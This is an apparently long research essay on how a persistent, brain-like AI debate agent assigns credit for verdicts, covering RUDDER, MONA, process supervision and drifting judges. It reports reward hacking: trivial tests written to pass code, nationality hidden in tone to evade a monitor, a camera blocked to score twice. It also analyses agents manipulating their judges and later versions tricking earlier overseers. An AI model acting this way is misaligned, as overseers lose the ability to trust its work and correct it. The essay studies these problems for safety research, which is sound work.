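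*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested the backward theory's prediction about rare rewards. Mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. They needed 94 trials on average to learn what the tone meant when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. Between half a minute and ten minutes, the amount they learned per reward grew in proportion to the interval, so the total time to learn stayed about the same. This relationship did not hold at an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

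Burke and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly as mice that got fifty. Extra tones without a reward didn't slow learning in the mice with ten-minute intervals. In the team's comparison, their own backward model fitted the results better than standard temporal-difference learning. A temporal-difference model came closer when they scaled its learning rate to the interval by hand, but it still learned too slowly when rewards were far apart.

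A brain-like agent that followed the same rule would learn more from each verdict when verdicts were rarer, but it would still face the sample-size problem. In these experiments, sugar always followed the tone, so a few examples were enough to learn the connection. A habit that raises the win rate from 50% to 52% would take thousands of debates to detect, and an agent that made large updates after each verdict would mostly be learning from luck.

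### Machine methods for long delays

*RUDDER* (2018), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, passes credit directly to events that happened long before the final reward. It trains a network to read a whole sequence of events and predict the total reward at the end. When an event changes the prediction, the agent immediately receives that change as a reward. Suppose the predicted chance of winning a debate starts at 0.50, rises to 0.55 after the opening, rises to 0.80 when the agent produces a laboratory report, and falls to 0.75 after a clumsy reply. The agent then wins. It gets 0.05 for the opening, 0.25 for the report and −0.05 for the reply, and the remaining 0.25 comes with the verdict.

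On artificial tasks, this method's advantage over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay. The method avoids the slow chain because its network learns each prediction directly from the final result. But the network needs enough final results, so in debate the shortage of verdicts would limit the network's training instead.

Temporal value transport, from Hung and colleagues (2019), relies on the agent's memory. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the algorithm adds the agent's current value estimate to the reward for that moment. In one task, an agent could look for a coloured square in the first room, for no reward. It then spent half a minute collecting apples in a second room before it had to choose the matching colour in a third. Ordinary agents learned to collect the apples but not to look for the square, while the agent with value transport also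 learned to look for the square.

This seems well suited to a brain-like agent, which would have a lasting memory anyway. If the judge asked about salt in the bridge, the agent would remember deciding that morning to take a sample, and that decision would get credit. But a bad assumption that the agent never thought about again would get no blame, no matter how much damage it had done.

Later methods try to separate the causes of a reward from coincidences. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo and colleagues, 2021) learns how much each earlier state contributes to a later reward. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2023) estimates whether the agent would have got the same reward if it had acted differently. That is the right question for a debate, but answering it requires a good model of how the critic and judge would have responded. The experiments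 used games and small simulated worlds in which an agent could try again many times, so they don't show that the methods would work with ten verdicts a day.

### Starting again from the same point

Language-model training often avoids these difficulties by sampling several replies from the same point, as Kenton and colleagues do for a single turn. The replies share everything before that turn, so earlier turns can't explain why one did better than another. Luck still affects the comparison somewhat, because each reply gets only one continuation, and a good critique might meet an unusually good rebuttal.

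Restarting also reduces the number of verdicts the agent needs. Suppose half of an agent's debates are on easy questions, where it wins 90% of the time, and half are on hard ones, where it wins 10%. It wins half its debates overall, and most of the variation in its results comes from differences between the questions. If it could restart from the same point and try both openings on each question, it would need about 3,500 debates with each opening to detect the two-point difference, instead of 9,800.

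A persistent agent can't restart in this way, because it keeps its memory of the first attempt. By the second attempt, that memory includes the critic's reply and the judge's opinion, and the agent's value estimates have already changed. A language model can restart, because the training program can give it the same text again before updating its weights.

The designers could get around this by copying the agent. They could pause it just before a critique, make eight copies, and have each write a different critique. If they kept one copy and deleted the rest, they could reward it with its own verdict minus the average of all eight. With a verdict of 0.75 and an average of 0.60, it would get 0.15 for doing better than average, whether the question was easy or hard. But it would have learned from only one of the eight attempts. To keep what all eight learned, the designers would have to merge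 eight world models and eight sets of value estimates that had already begun to diverge, and nobody has shown how to do that for a brain-like agent.

Each copy would also need a fresh judge. A model is easy to copy, but a person who has read one critique can't judge the next as if they hadn't read the first. Eight different people would disagree for reasons unrelated to the critiques. And if a debate led to a real-world action, such as drilling into the bridge, the copies couldn't all take different actions on the same bridge.

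The agent could also use its world model to predict how the judge would have responded to each alternative critique. This would be quick and would need no copies, but the predicted verdicts would be only as accurate as the world model.

### When a prediction can stand in for the verdict

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the designers use it. Suppose an agent makes a dramatic claim that raises its predicted chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, when its real chance is still 0.5, and the verdict comes 100 thoughts later. If the agent's reward for each thought is the prediction itself, as with the assessor trained on verdicts, it gets an undeserved 0.2 per thought, or 20 in total.

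If the agent's reward is the change in the prediction, as in RUDDER, it gets an undeserved 0.2 once. When the verdict arrives, the prediction falls from 0.7 to an average of 0.5, and the agent loses that 0.2. The errors cancel over the whole debate, but the dramatic claim has still received some credit, and the penalty may fall on a later thought that didn't cause the error.

The cancellation isn't exact if the agent discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the loss 100 thoughts later counts for only 0.07, so the dramatic claim still brings a net gain of 0.13. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this gain can be removed by making the reward γ times the new prediction minus the old one, which subtracts a little reward for every moment that the prediction stays high. Under this rule, adding the predictions doesn't change which strategies are best.

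None of this works unless the verdict eventually arrives. If only one debate in 100 went to the judge, the agent would keep its undeserved 0.2 in the other 99. The designers could pick the judged debates at random and multiply each correction by 100. The errors would cancel on average, but the corrections would be so large and erratic that the agent would again need many verdicts to average them out.

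Some evidence suggests that learned predictions are weakest where they would be most useful. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) examined the value estimates that language models learn while training on mathematics problems. The estimates were often poor, and hardly better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Restarting from each step and sampling several endings gave better estimates, but a persistent agent can't do this unless somebody copies the agent.

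A biased predictor can be more accurate than a small number of verdicts. Suppose a predictor has no random noise but overrates one of the agent's two openings by 0.02 relative to the other. A comparison based on 100 real verdicts for each opening would typically be off by 0.07, so the predictor is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at 1,250 verdicts for each opening. Beyond that the verdicts are more accurate, because their noise keeps averaging out while the predictor's bias stays the same. An agent that never stops learning will eventually pass this point for any habit it uses often, so its designers should let it rely on predictions early on and give real verdicts more weight as they accumulate.

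## Which thoughts a verdict rewards

A judge sees only what the debaters say, but learning changes the thoughts that made them say it. Different thoughts can lead to the same sentence, so a verdict on the sentence doesn't show which thoughts deserve the credit. Nobody has measured how a brain-like agent would divide the credit, so the claims about that below are based on the learning rules and Byrnes's description of the brain. The numbers in the worked examples are invented. The experiments on finer feedback used language models and small simulated worlds.

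### Three thoughts behind one win

Suppose the agent correctly tells the judge that road salt cracked the bridge, and wins. Just before it spoke, it had three thoughts. "Check the data" led it to a chloride measurement, "this judge likes confident wording" made it say "certainly" instead of "probably", and "the opponent is weak on statistics" made it rest its case on a calculation that the opponent was unlikely to challenge.

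Suppose also that the agent predicts its chance of winning by starting from 0.30 and adding 0.10 for each of these thoughts, which gives 0.60. The win produces a reward prediction error of 0.40. With a learning rate of 0.1, each thought's contribution rises by 0.04, to 0.14. The increase is the same for all three because all three were present.

More wins don't teach the agent how much each factor contributes if the factors always occur together. Suppose checking the data adds 0.10 to the chance of winning, confident wording adds 0.30 and the opponent's weakness adds 0.20, so that together they raise it from 30% to 90%. The learned contributions settle at 0.20 each, which overrates checking the data and underrates confident wording. The total is still correct, so nothing pushes the agent to revise the split.

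The thoughts can be separated only by arranging debates in which one is missing. The last column below uses the same statistical test as the earlier comparison of two openings.

| Change to the debate | Win rate after the change (invented) | Debates needed with the change, and again without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses plain wording | 60% | 29 |
| The opponent is good at statistics | 70% | 59 |
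| The agent doesn't check the data | 80% | 196 |

With these numbers, the effect of confident wording is the easiest to find and the effect of checking the data is the hardest. The designers should also change the judge, since another judge may dislike confident wording. The most useful debates would be on questions where the data contradict the agent's first guess, because checking the data changes the agent's answer, while confident wording only changes how the answer sounds. But the designers would need to know the right answers to these questions.

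An agent that wants to win has little reason to run these tests itself, because each one requires giving up something it expects to help. Credit also depends on the order in which the agent notices things. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers", meaning that the first good predictor tends to stay. Suppose the agent always checks the data out of habit, but at first notices only its own confident wording. The wording gets credit for the whole 0.60. When the agent later notices its data checks, it already expects to win 90% of the time, so the checks get no credit.

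### Credit through the agent's own explanation

Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. He imagines that somebody punches him in the back while he is thinking about last night's television. If his brain assigned blame instantly, he would expect back pain whenever he thought of the programme. He thinks this mostly doesn't happen, because the thought of the punch replaces the thought of the programme before his brain assigns blame.

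A verdict would probably work in a similar way. By the time the agent reacts to a win, it may already be thinking about why it won, and that explanation comes from its own world model. If it thinks "I won because I sounded sure", confident wording gets most of the credit. If the judge explains that the chloride measurement settled the question, the agent could learn from one debate what would otherwise take about 400 debates. But the agent would learn from an explanation whether or not it was true. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love when she was actually coming down with flu.

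A reader of Byrnes's series described a mistake that lasted much longer. The reader's brother liked mushrooms as a boy. After eating some at a restaurant, he got car-sick on the winding mountain roads home and vomited. He hated mushrooms from then on.

Byrnes explains such cases by proposing that nausea creates an aversion to whatever a person tasted a few hours earlier. The neurons that represent a taste stay in a special state for hours after they fire, and the brain's nausea predictor may receive information about tastes but not about sights and sounds. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with nausea or a sound with an electric shock, but not a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. So the boy's brain may have linked his nausea to the mushrooms because its nausea predictor received no information about the road, whatever he consciously believed.

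Designers could deliberately restrict the candidates for credit, for example by building a Thought Assessor that receives information about the agent's evidence but not the judge's personality. It could then never credit the thought "this judge likes confident wording". But if confident wording did win the debate, the assessor would credit whatever evidence the agent happened to use, much as the boy's brain blamed the mushrooms.

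A mistaken explanation can turn into a lasting preference. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After a while, credit assignment gave him a preference for taking out the phone, and he started doing it without knowing why. An agent that wins debates because of its data checks, but credits its confident wording, could come to like confident wording for its own sake and use it in reports that no judge will read. As long as the data checks keep winning debates, the verdicts will seem to confirm the preference.

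Telling the agent about the mistake may not be enough, because learned value changes a lot with direct experience but very little with hearsay. Byrnes, for example, knows that cocaine would cause intense feelings, but he has never taken it, and the thought of taking it doesn't excite him. An agent could likewise read a convincing study showing that wording makes no difference, believe it, and still prefer to sound certain.

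### Approving one step at a time

The judge could score every turn instead of the whole debate. If the agent presented its data in the first turn and attacked the critic's statistics in the third, the scores would show which turn the judge preferred, but they wouldn't separate two thoughts that went into the same sentence. The agent could also still set traps, such as defining "damage" loosely in the first turn to win on a technicality in the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the later reward back to the loose definition.

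Process-based supervision rewards steps on their merits, whatever the outcome. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argues for it with the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought gives two reasons to train AI this way. For some questions, such as long-range forecasts, the outcome comes too late to use in training. Where outcomes are available, a capable system will eventually learn to game how people measure them.

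Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a learning rule. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be later, without seeing what it actually leads to. The agent learns from that score and from any immediate reward, but no reward passes back from later steps. In the formula for the reward prediction error, this means setting γ to 0:

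δ = r − V(now)

Here r includes the overseer's approval. Suppose a clear definition of "damage" gets an approval of 0.7 and leads to later rewards of 0.4, while a slippery definition gets 0.6 and leads to later rewards of 0.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning (with no discounting) adds the two numbers, so it favours the slippery definition, by 1.4 to 1.1. MONA leaves out the later rewards, so it favours the clear definition, even if the overseer never notices that the other is slippery.

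The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA got less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

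In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities didn't affect its decisions.

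The third task was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice, but with MONA it pushed in a single box and stopped.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen model decided after reading the rewritten application, the tone code reappeared. For debate, this rules out scoring a turn by playing the debate out to a verdict, as Kenton and colleagues do. Using approval scores from a predictor trained on final verdicts would cause much of the same problem.

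*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval on the grid task. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

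Debate could supply the approval. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about *MONA*, one person imagined two models arguing for and against each action while a third judged. Another suggested showing a human judge two possible next steps and letting debaters argue about which is better. The judge would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and a model trained on the judge's choices would do most of the judging.

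This would remove the reward for traps that take many steps, but it wouldn't distinguish between the three thoughts behind the claim about road salt, because sounding certain to please the judge takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating within a step, and that the agent still has an incentive to sway whoever approves its current action.

A brain-like agent might also get around the ban on passing reward back. Suppose the judge approves a statement in the third turn, and the agent remembers the loose definition that made the statement possible. If credit goes to whichever thoughts are active, the definition gets some of it. To prevent this, designers would have to stop the agent from crediting remembered thoughts, which would remove one of its main ways of learning from experience.

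### Byrnes's objections and the replies

Byrnes had criticized the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). In the version he discusses, the agent thinks while cut off from the outside world and then proposes an action. People score some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each score changes only the thinking done since the last proposal. One step may include five hours of brainstorming that nobody can read.

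He agrees that this solves a narrow problem. Without it, an agent might do something slightly manipulative, get a better result, and learn to do more of the same. But the agent could still develop goals that its designers didn't intend. It has to predict what the auditors will think, and because the auditors care about the future, the agent may come to care about it too. Training wouldn't correct this as long as an agent with those goals scored well.

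Byrnes considers the drawback more serious. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't pick it out from a thousand similar ones. Or suppose the agent asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure, so the agent is rewarded for seeming to need the document. Byrnes suspects that an agent trained this way might achieve nothing significant.

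Holden Karnofsky, who had explained the approach to Byrnes, replied that unintended goals are noticeably less likely to cause trouble if training never rewards unintended outcomes. He also argued that a habit of making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind that leads to catastrophe, and Byrnes accepted this. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will usually earn less reward than ordinary training, and they don't recommend it for current systems. But they point out that people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have thought of, so the agent could still do better than its overseers. In a comment on the *MONA* blog post, Shah added that occasional mistaken approvals should make an agent less efficient but still useful. For example, if the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the overseer can approve going back on the next step.

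Byrnes worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't found. His point about the extra effort seems weaker for debate than for designing aeroplanes, because a debater has to give the judge understandable reasons anyway. A critic copied from the agent would also know the project's history and could tell the judge whether the question about bolts was worth asking. But the worry about unintended goals remains.

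### Judging a thought by its origin

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, wants feedback to cover the whole chain of thinking that produced a thought. This matters because even a thought like "check the data" can have different origins. One agent may check the data to find out whether it is right and another because numbers impress judges, and the two would behave the same way until the data was inconvenient.

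A separate overseer inside the agent could inspect its thoughts, but nothing would inspect the overseer. A commenter suggested that the agent log its thoughts and that one component read the log and adjust the whole system, including itself. The commenter guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve this in a few years, though the system might become too slow, or might remove its own ability to improve and get stuck.

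Demski agreed that the problem might not take many years, but doesn't think a log solves it. The agent would need beliefs about which ways of forming beliefs are good, and those beliefs would have to apply to themselves. Suppose it trusts data checks partly because it trusts its judges. A bad verdict that lowers its trust in judges should then also lower its trust in data checks, which may change how it interprets the verdict. Ordinary probability theory has no obvious rule for these further changes. Demski also wants the same system to meet several other demands, and solutions that work separately may not work together.

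### Whether people could grade thoughts

If feedback on statements doesn't distinguish between the thoughts behind them, people might try to grade the thoughts directly. Byrnes's first objection is that there are too many thoughts to grade. If an agent had ten thoughts a second, it would have 36,000 in an hour, and a person who spent a minute grading each would need 600 hours. He expects brain-like AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than people, and there could soon be millions of them.

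The thoughts would also be too strange to grade, since many would involve concepts the agent had invented. Byrnes compares grading them to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is playing from a list of the connections in his brain. Another AI couldn't easily grade them either. Byrnes doubts that even an equally capable one could follow the thoughts in real time, and someone would have to make that AI safe first.

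A reader objected that nobody needs to understand Carlsen's thoughts about chess. In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand thoughts either and relies on scores from the Thought Assessors. People could likewise train assessors to report things that people understand and care about. Byrnes agreed and revised his argument in March 2026. He now accepts that people might grade a scorecard with entries such as honesty and rule-following. But he sees no benefit in having a person grade each card, since everybody already knows that honesty is good and a program could do the grading instantly.

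The difficulty then becomes training the assessors, because verdicts alone won't teach them to tell whether the agent relied on evidence or played to the judge's tastes. The designers would need to create debates that deliberately separate the two, and label each one by how they set it up instead of by who won.

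## How the judge's standards and the agent's knowledge drift apart

The bridge adviser may still be working in ten years. By then its judges may want different things from an argument, and it will know much that it didn't know when it won its early debates. The judge's standards and the agent's knowledge can drift apart in four ways. The judge's criteria can change with experience. The judge can stay the same while the agent's arguments move to cases the judge handles badly. The agent can acquire concepts the judge has no words for. And the agent's own arguments can change the judge.

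Researchers have measured changes in human judges and in the models used in their place. The effects on a brain-like agent are derived from the learning rules. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Judges whose criteria change

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models grade a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, while others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad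 grades to answers that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they doubt that more time would have ended it, because the participants kept adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and lay users, but questions how much their criteria really changed and how much they were reacting to the particular answers they saw. This distinction matters less than it might seem for a persistent agent, because either way the verdict on an argument depends on what the judge has read before, much of which the agent wrote.

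A far larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and can prefer one, call a tie or reject both. The models in the analysed pairs hadn't changed, but the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair of models again, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained after controlling for the type of question and changes to the website. However, the data identify voters only by network address and don't include the questions, so the team couldn't compare votes on identical answers.

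Choices between the two answers changed less over time. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes fell in the first few months, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. This gives designers a reason to ask the judge which side argued better, as in the 2018 proposal, rather than whether one answer is good enough.

The Arena data also show how rising standards can hide progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). An agent rewarded for acceptance could improve that much with almost no change in its reward.

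Some inconsistency is only noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists each rate a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were so unstable that a change of less than 4.4 points in one person's rating meant little. They also tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings, but the apparent improvement vanished after they corrected for how each scientist's rating of the repeated idea had changed. That correction relied on only one idea per scientist, so despite its title, the paper is better evidence of noise than of drift. An agent can average out noise over many verdicts, but averaging old verdicts with new ones makes drift harder to follow.

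### A fixed judge and an agent that moves on

Suppose a judge is right about corrosion 90% of the time and about statistics 55% of the time. At first, a tenth of the agent's debates depend on statistics and the rest on corrosion, so the judge is right in 86.5% of them. If the agent's work later becomes more mathematical and four-fifths of its debates depend on statistics, the judge is right in only 62%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The agent may not have planned this shift, since repeating the arguments that win is enough to cause it.

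The judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models' essay scores with people's and found, in an exploratory analysis, that some models' severity differed between good and bad essays. An agent scored by such a judge would face a different standard as it improved, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for the change.

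Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the model being overseen. They rated models' general ability using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then scored the models separately on particular oversight games, including debates about a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better in these debates, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. On another set of questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

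This suggests that a debater's growing ability isn't dangerous by itself. But the tests used existing models that hadn't trained against the judge. A proposer that Google DeepMind trained without a critic learned to exploit a frozen judge within one run, so an agent with years of practice could do much more damage than the tests of existing models suggest. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other.

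### Concepts the judge has no words for

Nobody has measured this drift in an agent trained on verdicts, but it follows from how value estimates attach to concepts. Suppose the agent wins 70% of the debates in which it blames corrosion, so its value estimate for "corrosion did it" is 0.70. Later it learns to distinguish corrosion caused by road salt from corrosion caused by electric current leaking from a tramline. Both new concepts start with that value, but the agent's salt explanations are right 90% of the time and its tramline explanations 50%.

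If the judge understood the difference, the two estimates would gradually diverge. But a judge who knows only the word "corrosion" might accept both explanations 70% of the time, and then both estimates would stay at 0.70 however many debates the agent held. The agent's world model might contain good evidence that the tramline explanations are weak, but the verdicts would give the agent no reason to prefer the salt explanations.

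Byrnes expects an agent to end up with a somewhat incoherent mix of motivations as its concepts change. But a monitor that vetoes thoughts when the agent's assessors disagree wouldn't catch the tramline problem, because the two concepts inherited the same value.

The agent could explain the new distinction to the judge, as a human expert would. The judge might then give better verdicts, but the agent would be choosing what the judge learned.

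### Judges changed by the arguments they hear

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to describe this mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function. They write it as R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an action, such as their beliefs, preferences and mood. Each action by the AI can change θ as well as the outside world. If the person's current state supplies the reward at every step t, the AI maximizes the sum of

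R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the action. The AI can therefore increase its total by changing θ.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He gives the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later showing +100. Over three or more steps, the AI gets the most reward by converting him. For a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence always earns the AI more reward over a long enough period if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best it could get without influence.

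A persistent agent has a very long time to benefit from influencing its judge. Suppose it could persuade the judge to prefer the kind of statistical evidence it is good at producing. If this takes 20 debates and lowers the agent's expected wins by 0.1 in each, it gives up 2 wins in total. If its win rate is then 5 percentage points higher, it makes up those wins in 40 debates, or four days at ten debates a day.

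Making the agent short-sighted would remove only some of these incentives. Clickbait gets an immediate click and erodes readers' trust in a website only later, so a short-sighted recommender system would choose it.

Debate offers some protection that the single AI in these examples lacks. If the proposer biases the judge in its own favour, this puts the critic at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to object. But the critic has no such reason if a change in the judge benefits both debaters.

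Designers could instead reward the agent according to the judge's original standards. The agent would then gain nothing by persuading the judge to adopt easier standards, but the reward would also ignore any legitimate improvement in the judge. If the original judge believed that salt can't damage concrete, the agent would have to keep arguing as if that were true. Rewarding by original standards can also make someone miserable. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

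Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case means the AI has to do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics could describe a welcome change under a different story. A judge who learns some chemistry from a debate may therefore have the same formal description as one who is tricked.

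### Keeping up with a moving standard

Even when the agent has no influence over the judge, it has to notice that the standard has moved. Suppose a certain type of argument becomes steadily less likely to win, with its win rate falling by 0.001 per verdict. Each update of the agent's value estimate removes a fraction α of its error on average, where α is the learning rate, while the drift adds 0.001. The error settles where these balance:

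lag = 0.001 / α

With a learning rate of 0.05, the lag is 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.005, it is 0.2, so the agent would expect to win 70% of the time with an argument that now wins 50%.

A higher learning rate also makes the estimate noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for wins and losses, the noise in the estimate is

noise = 0.5 × √(α / (2 − α))

This gives about 0.08 for a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.025 for a rate of 0.005. The total error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the squared noise.

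| Learning rate | Lag | Noise | Total error with drift | Total error with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.202 | 0.025 |

The best rate for this drift is about 0.025. If the standard stopped moving, that rate would leave more than twice as much error as 0.005. In general, the best rate is approximately

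α = (4c² / σ²)^(1/3)

where c is the drift per verdict and σ is the standard deviation of a verdict. A standard that moves eight times as fast needs a learning rate four times as high. No single rate suits an agent whose judges have changing tastes in wording but never change their minds about arithmetic.

Rare verdicts make the problem worse because the standard moves further between them. Suppose the win rate for an argument changed as fast as the Arena's rejection rate, by 0.0171 a month. At ten debates a day, the win rate would change by about 0.00006 per verdict, and the best learning rate would be about 0.004, with a total error of about 0.03. At one debate a month, the best learning rate would be about 0.17, with a total error of about 0.18.

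The agent could keep two estimates, one fast and one slow. With rates of 0.05 and 0.005 and the drift in the table, they would differ by 0.18 on average, with noise of about 0.07, so a large gap would be a good sign of drift. The agent could use the fast estimate while the gap stayed large and the slow one otherwise. But the gap wouldn't show whether the judge had become stricter or the agent's arguments had become worse.

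### Finding out what has changed

*Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that use one language model to evaluate another. It proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples and having the model judge score them again from time to time. Since the examples never change, a change in their scores must come from the judge. For debate, the designers could store some finished transcripts and mix a few into the judge's work each week.

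The Arena data suggest that fixed references work well. Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, seventeen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average apparent decline across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes in votes on other unchanged models, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

Having several people judge the same debates is a less effective way to detect changing standards than having them rescore old transcripts. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that changes in an agent from one fortnight to the next explained only 1.4% of the variation in its scores, while adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Giving some cases to two reviewers can show that one is stricter than the other. But if both become stricter together, their scores fall just as they would if the agent had become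 worse. Rescoring old transcripts would reveal the change, provided the reviewers didn't remember them.

Old transcripts can't reveal every kind of drift, though. A frozen judge will keep giving those transcripts the same scores even if the agent's new arguments exploit its weaknesses. The designers would also need recent debates on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend something similar before using debate on a new kind of task. They would label a small sample, check that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and read some debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

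### Replacing the judge

Once designers know that a judge has fallen behind, they can retrain it or install a newer model. But the new judge may apply a different standard, and it is hard to predict whether that standard will be stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher by having old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new version of one model was clearly more lenient. Another seemed stricter on specially constructed examples, but less so on ordinary proposals. The third was only slightly more lenient on average, but its ranking changed more, with 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differing between versions.

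Unrelated models can differ even more. On one set of essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the models' spread was 15% to 33%. A model could rank essays much as people did and still be far too harsh, so checking only that a new judge's rankings agree with the old one's would miss a difference in severity.

Suppose a replacement judge scores every argument 0.2 lower than the old one did. At a learning rate of 0.05, the agent needs about 45 verdicts to make nine-tenths of the adjustment, and at 0.005 it needs about 460. Until then, even its best arguments earn less reward than it predicts, so it weakens good habits along with bad ones. The designers could reduce this effect by having both judges score the same old debates and adjusting for the average difference. This wouldn't help if the new judge also ranked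 the arguments differently.

A newer judge isn't always better, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges from successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another. Only the step from the smallest model to the next size up brought a reliable improvement. An answer's length and position still swayed the stronger judges, though less than the weaker ones. Asking the same judge several times helped little when it kept making the same mistakes.

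### Earlier versions and chains of agents

An earlier copy of the agent would make a more knowledgeable judge than most people. It would share many of the agent's concepts, and designers could keep its standards fixed by switching off its learning. Byrnes thinks that giving an earlier version a veto over a later one is reasonable and perhaps good, but he warns that the later version might trick the earlier one, or might have changed for the better and be held back by the veto.

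The age of the copy matters. Yesterday's copy would understand nearly everything the agent said but share nearly all its mistakes. A copy from five years ago would not have the agent's recent bad habits but might not understand the tramline argument. The agent would also remember being that copy, so it would have an unusually good idea of what would persuade the copy.

Designers could try to bridge the gap with a chain of agents, each judging a slightly more capable one. Byrnes has three objections. First, he doesn't know how one agent would monitor the next, and he won't accept the answer that the AIs will figure it out. Second, somebody has to supervise the first agent. If people do this by approving what it does, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. If they could instead build a first agent that reliably imitated a person, he thinks there would be simpler ways to use it than in a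 chain. Third, the designers' intentions could become distorted as they passed from agent to agent.

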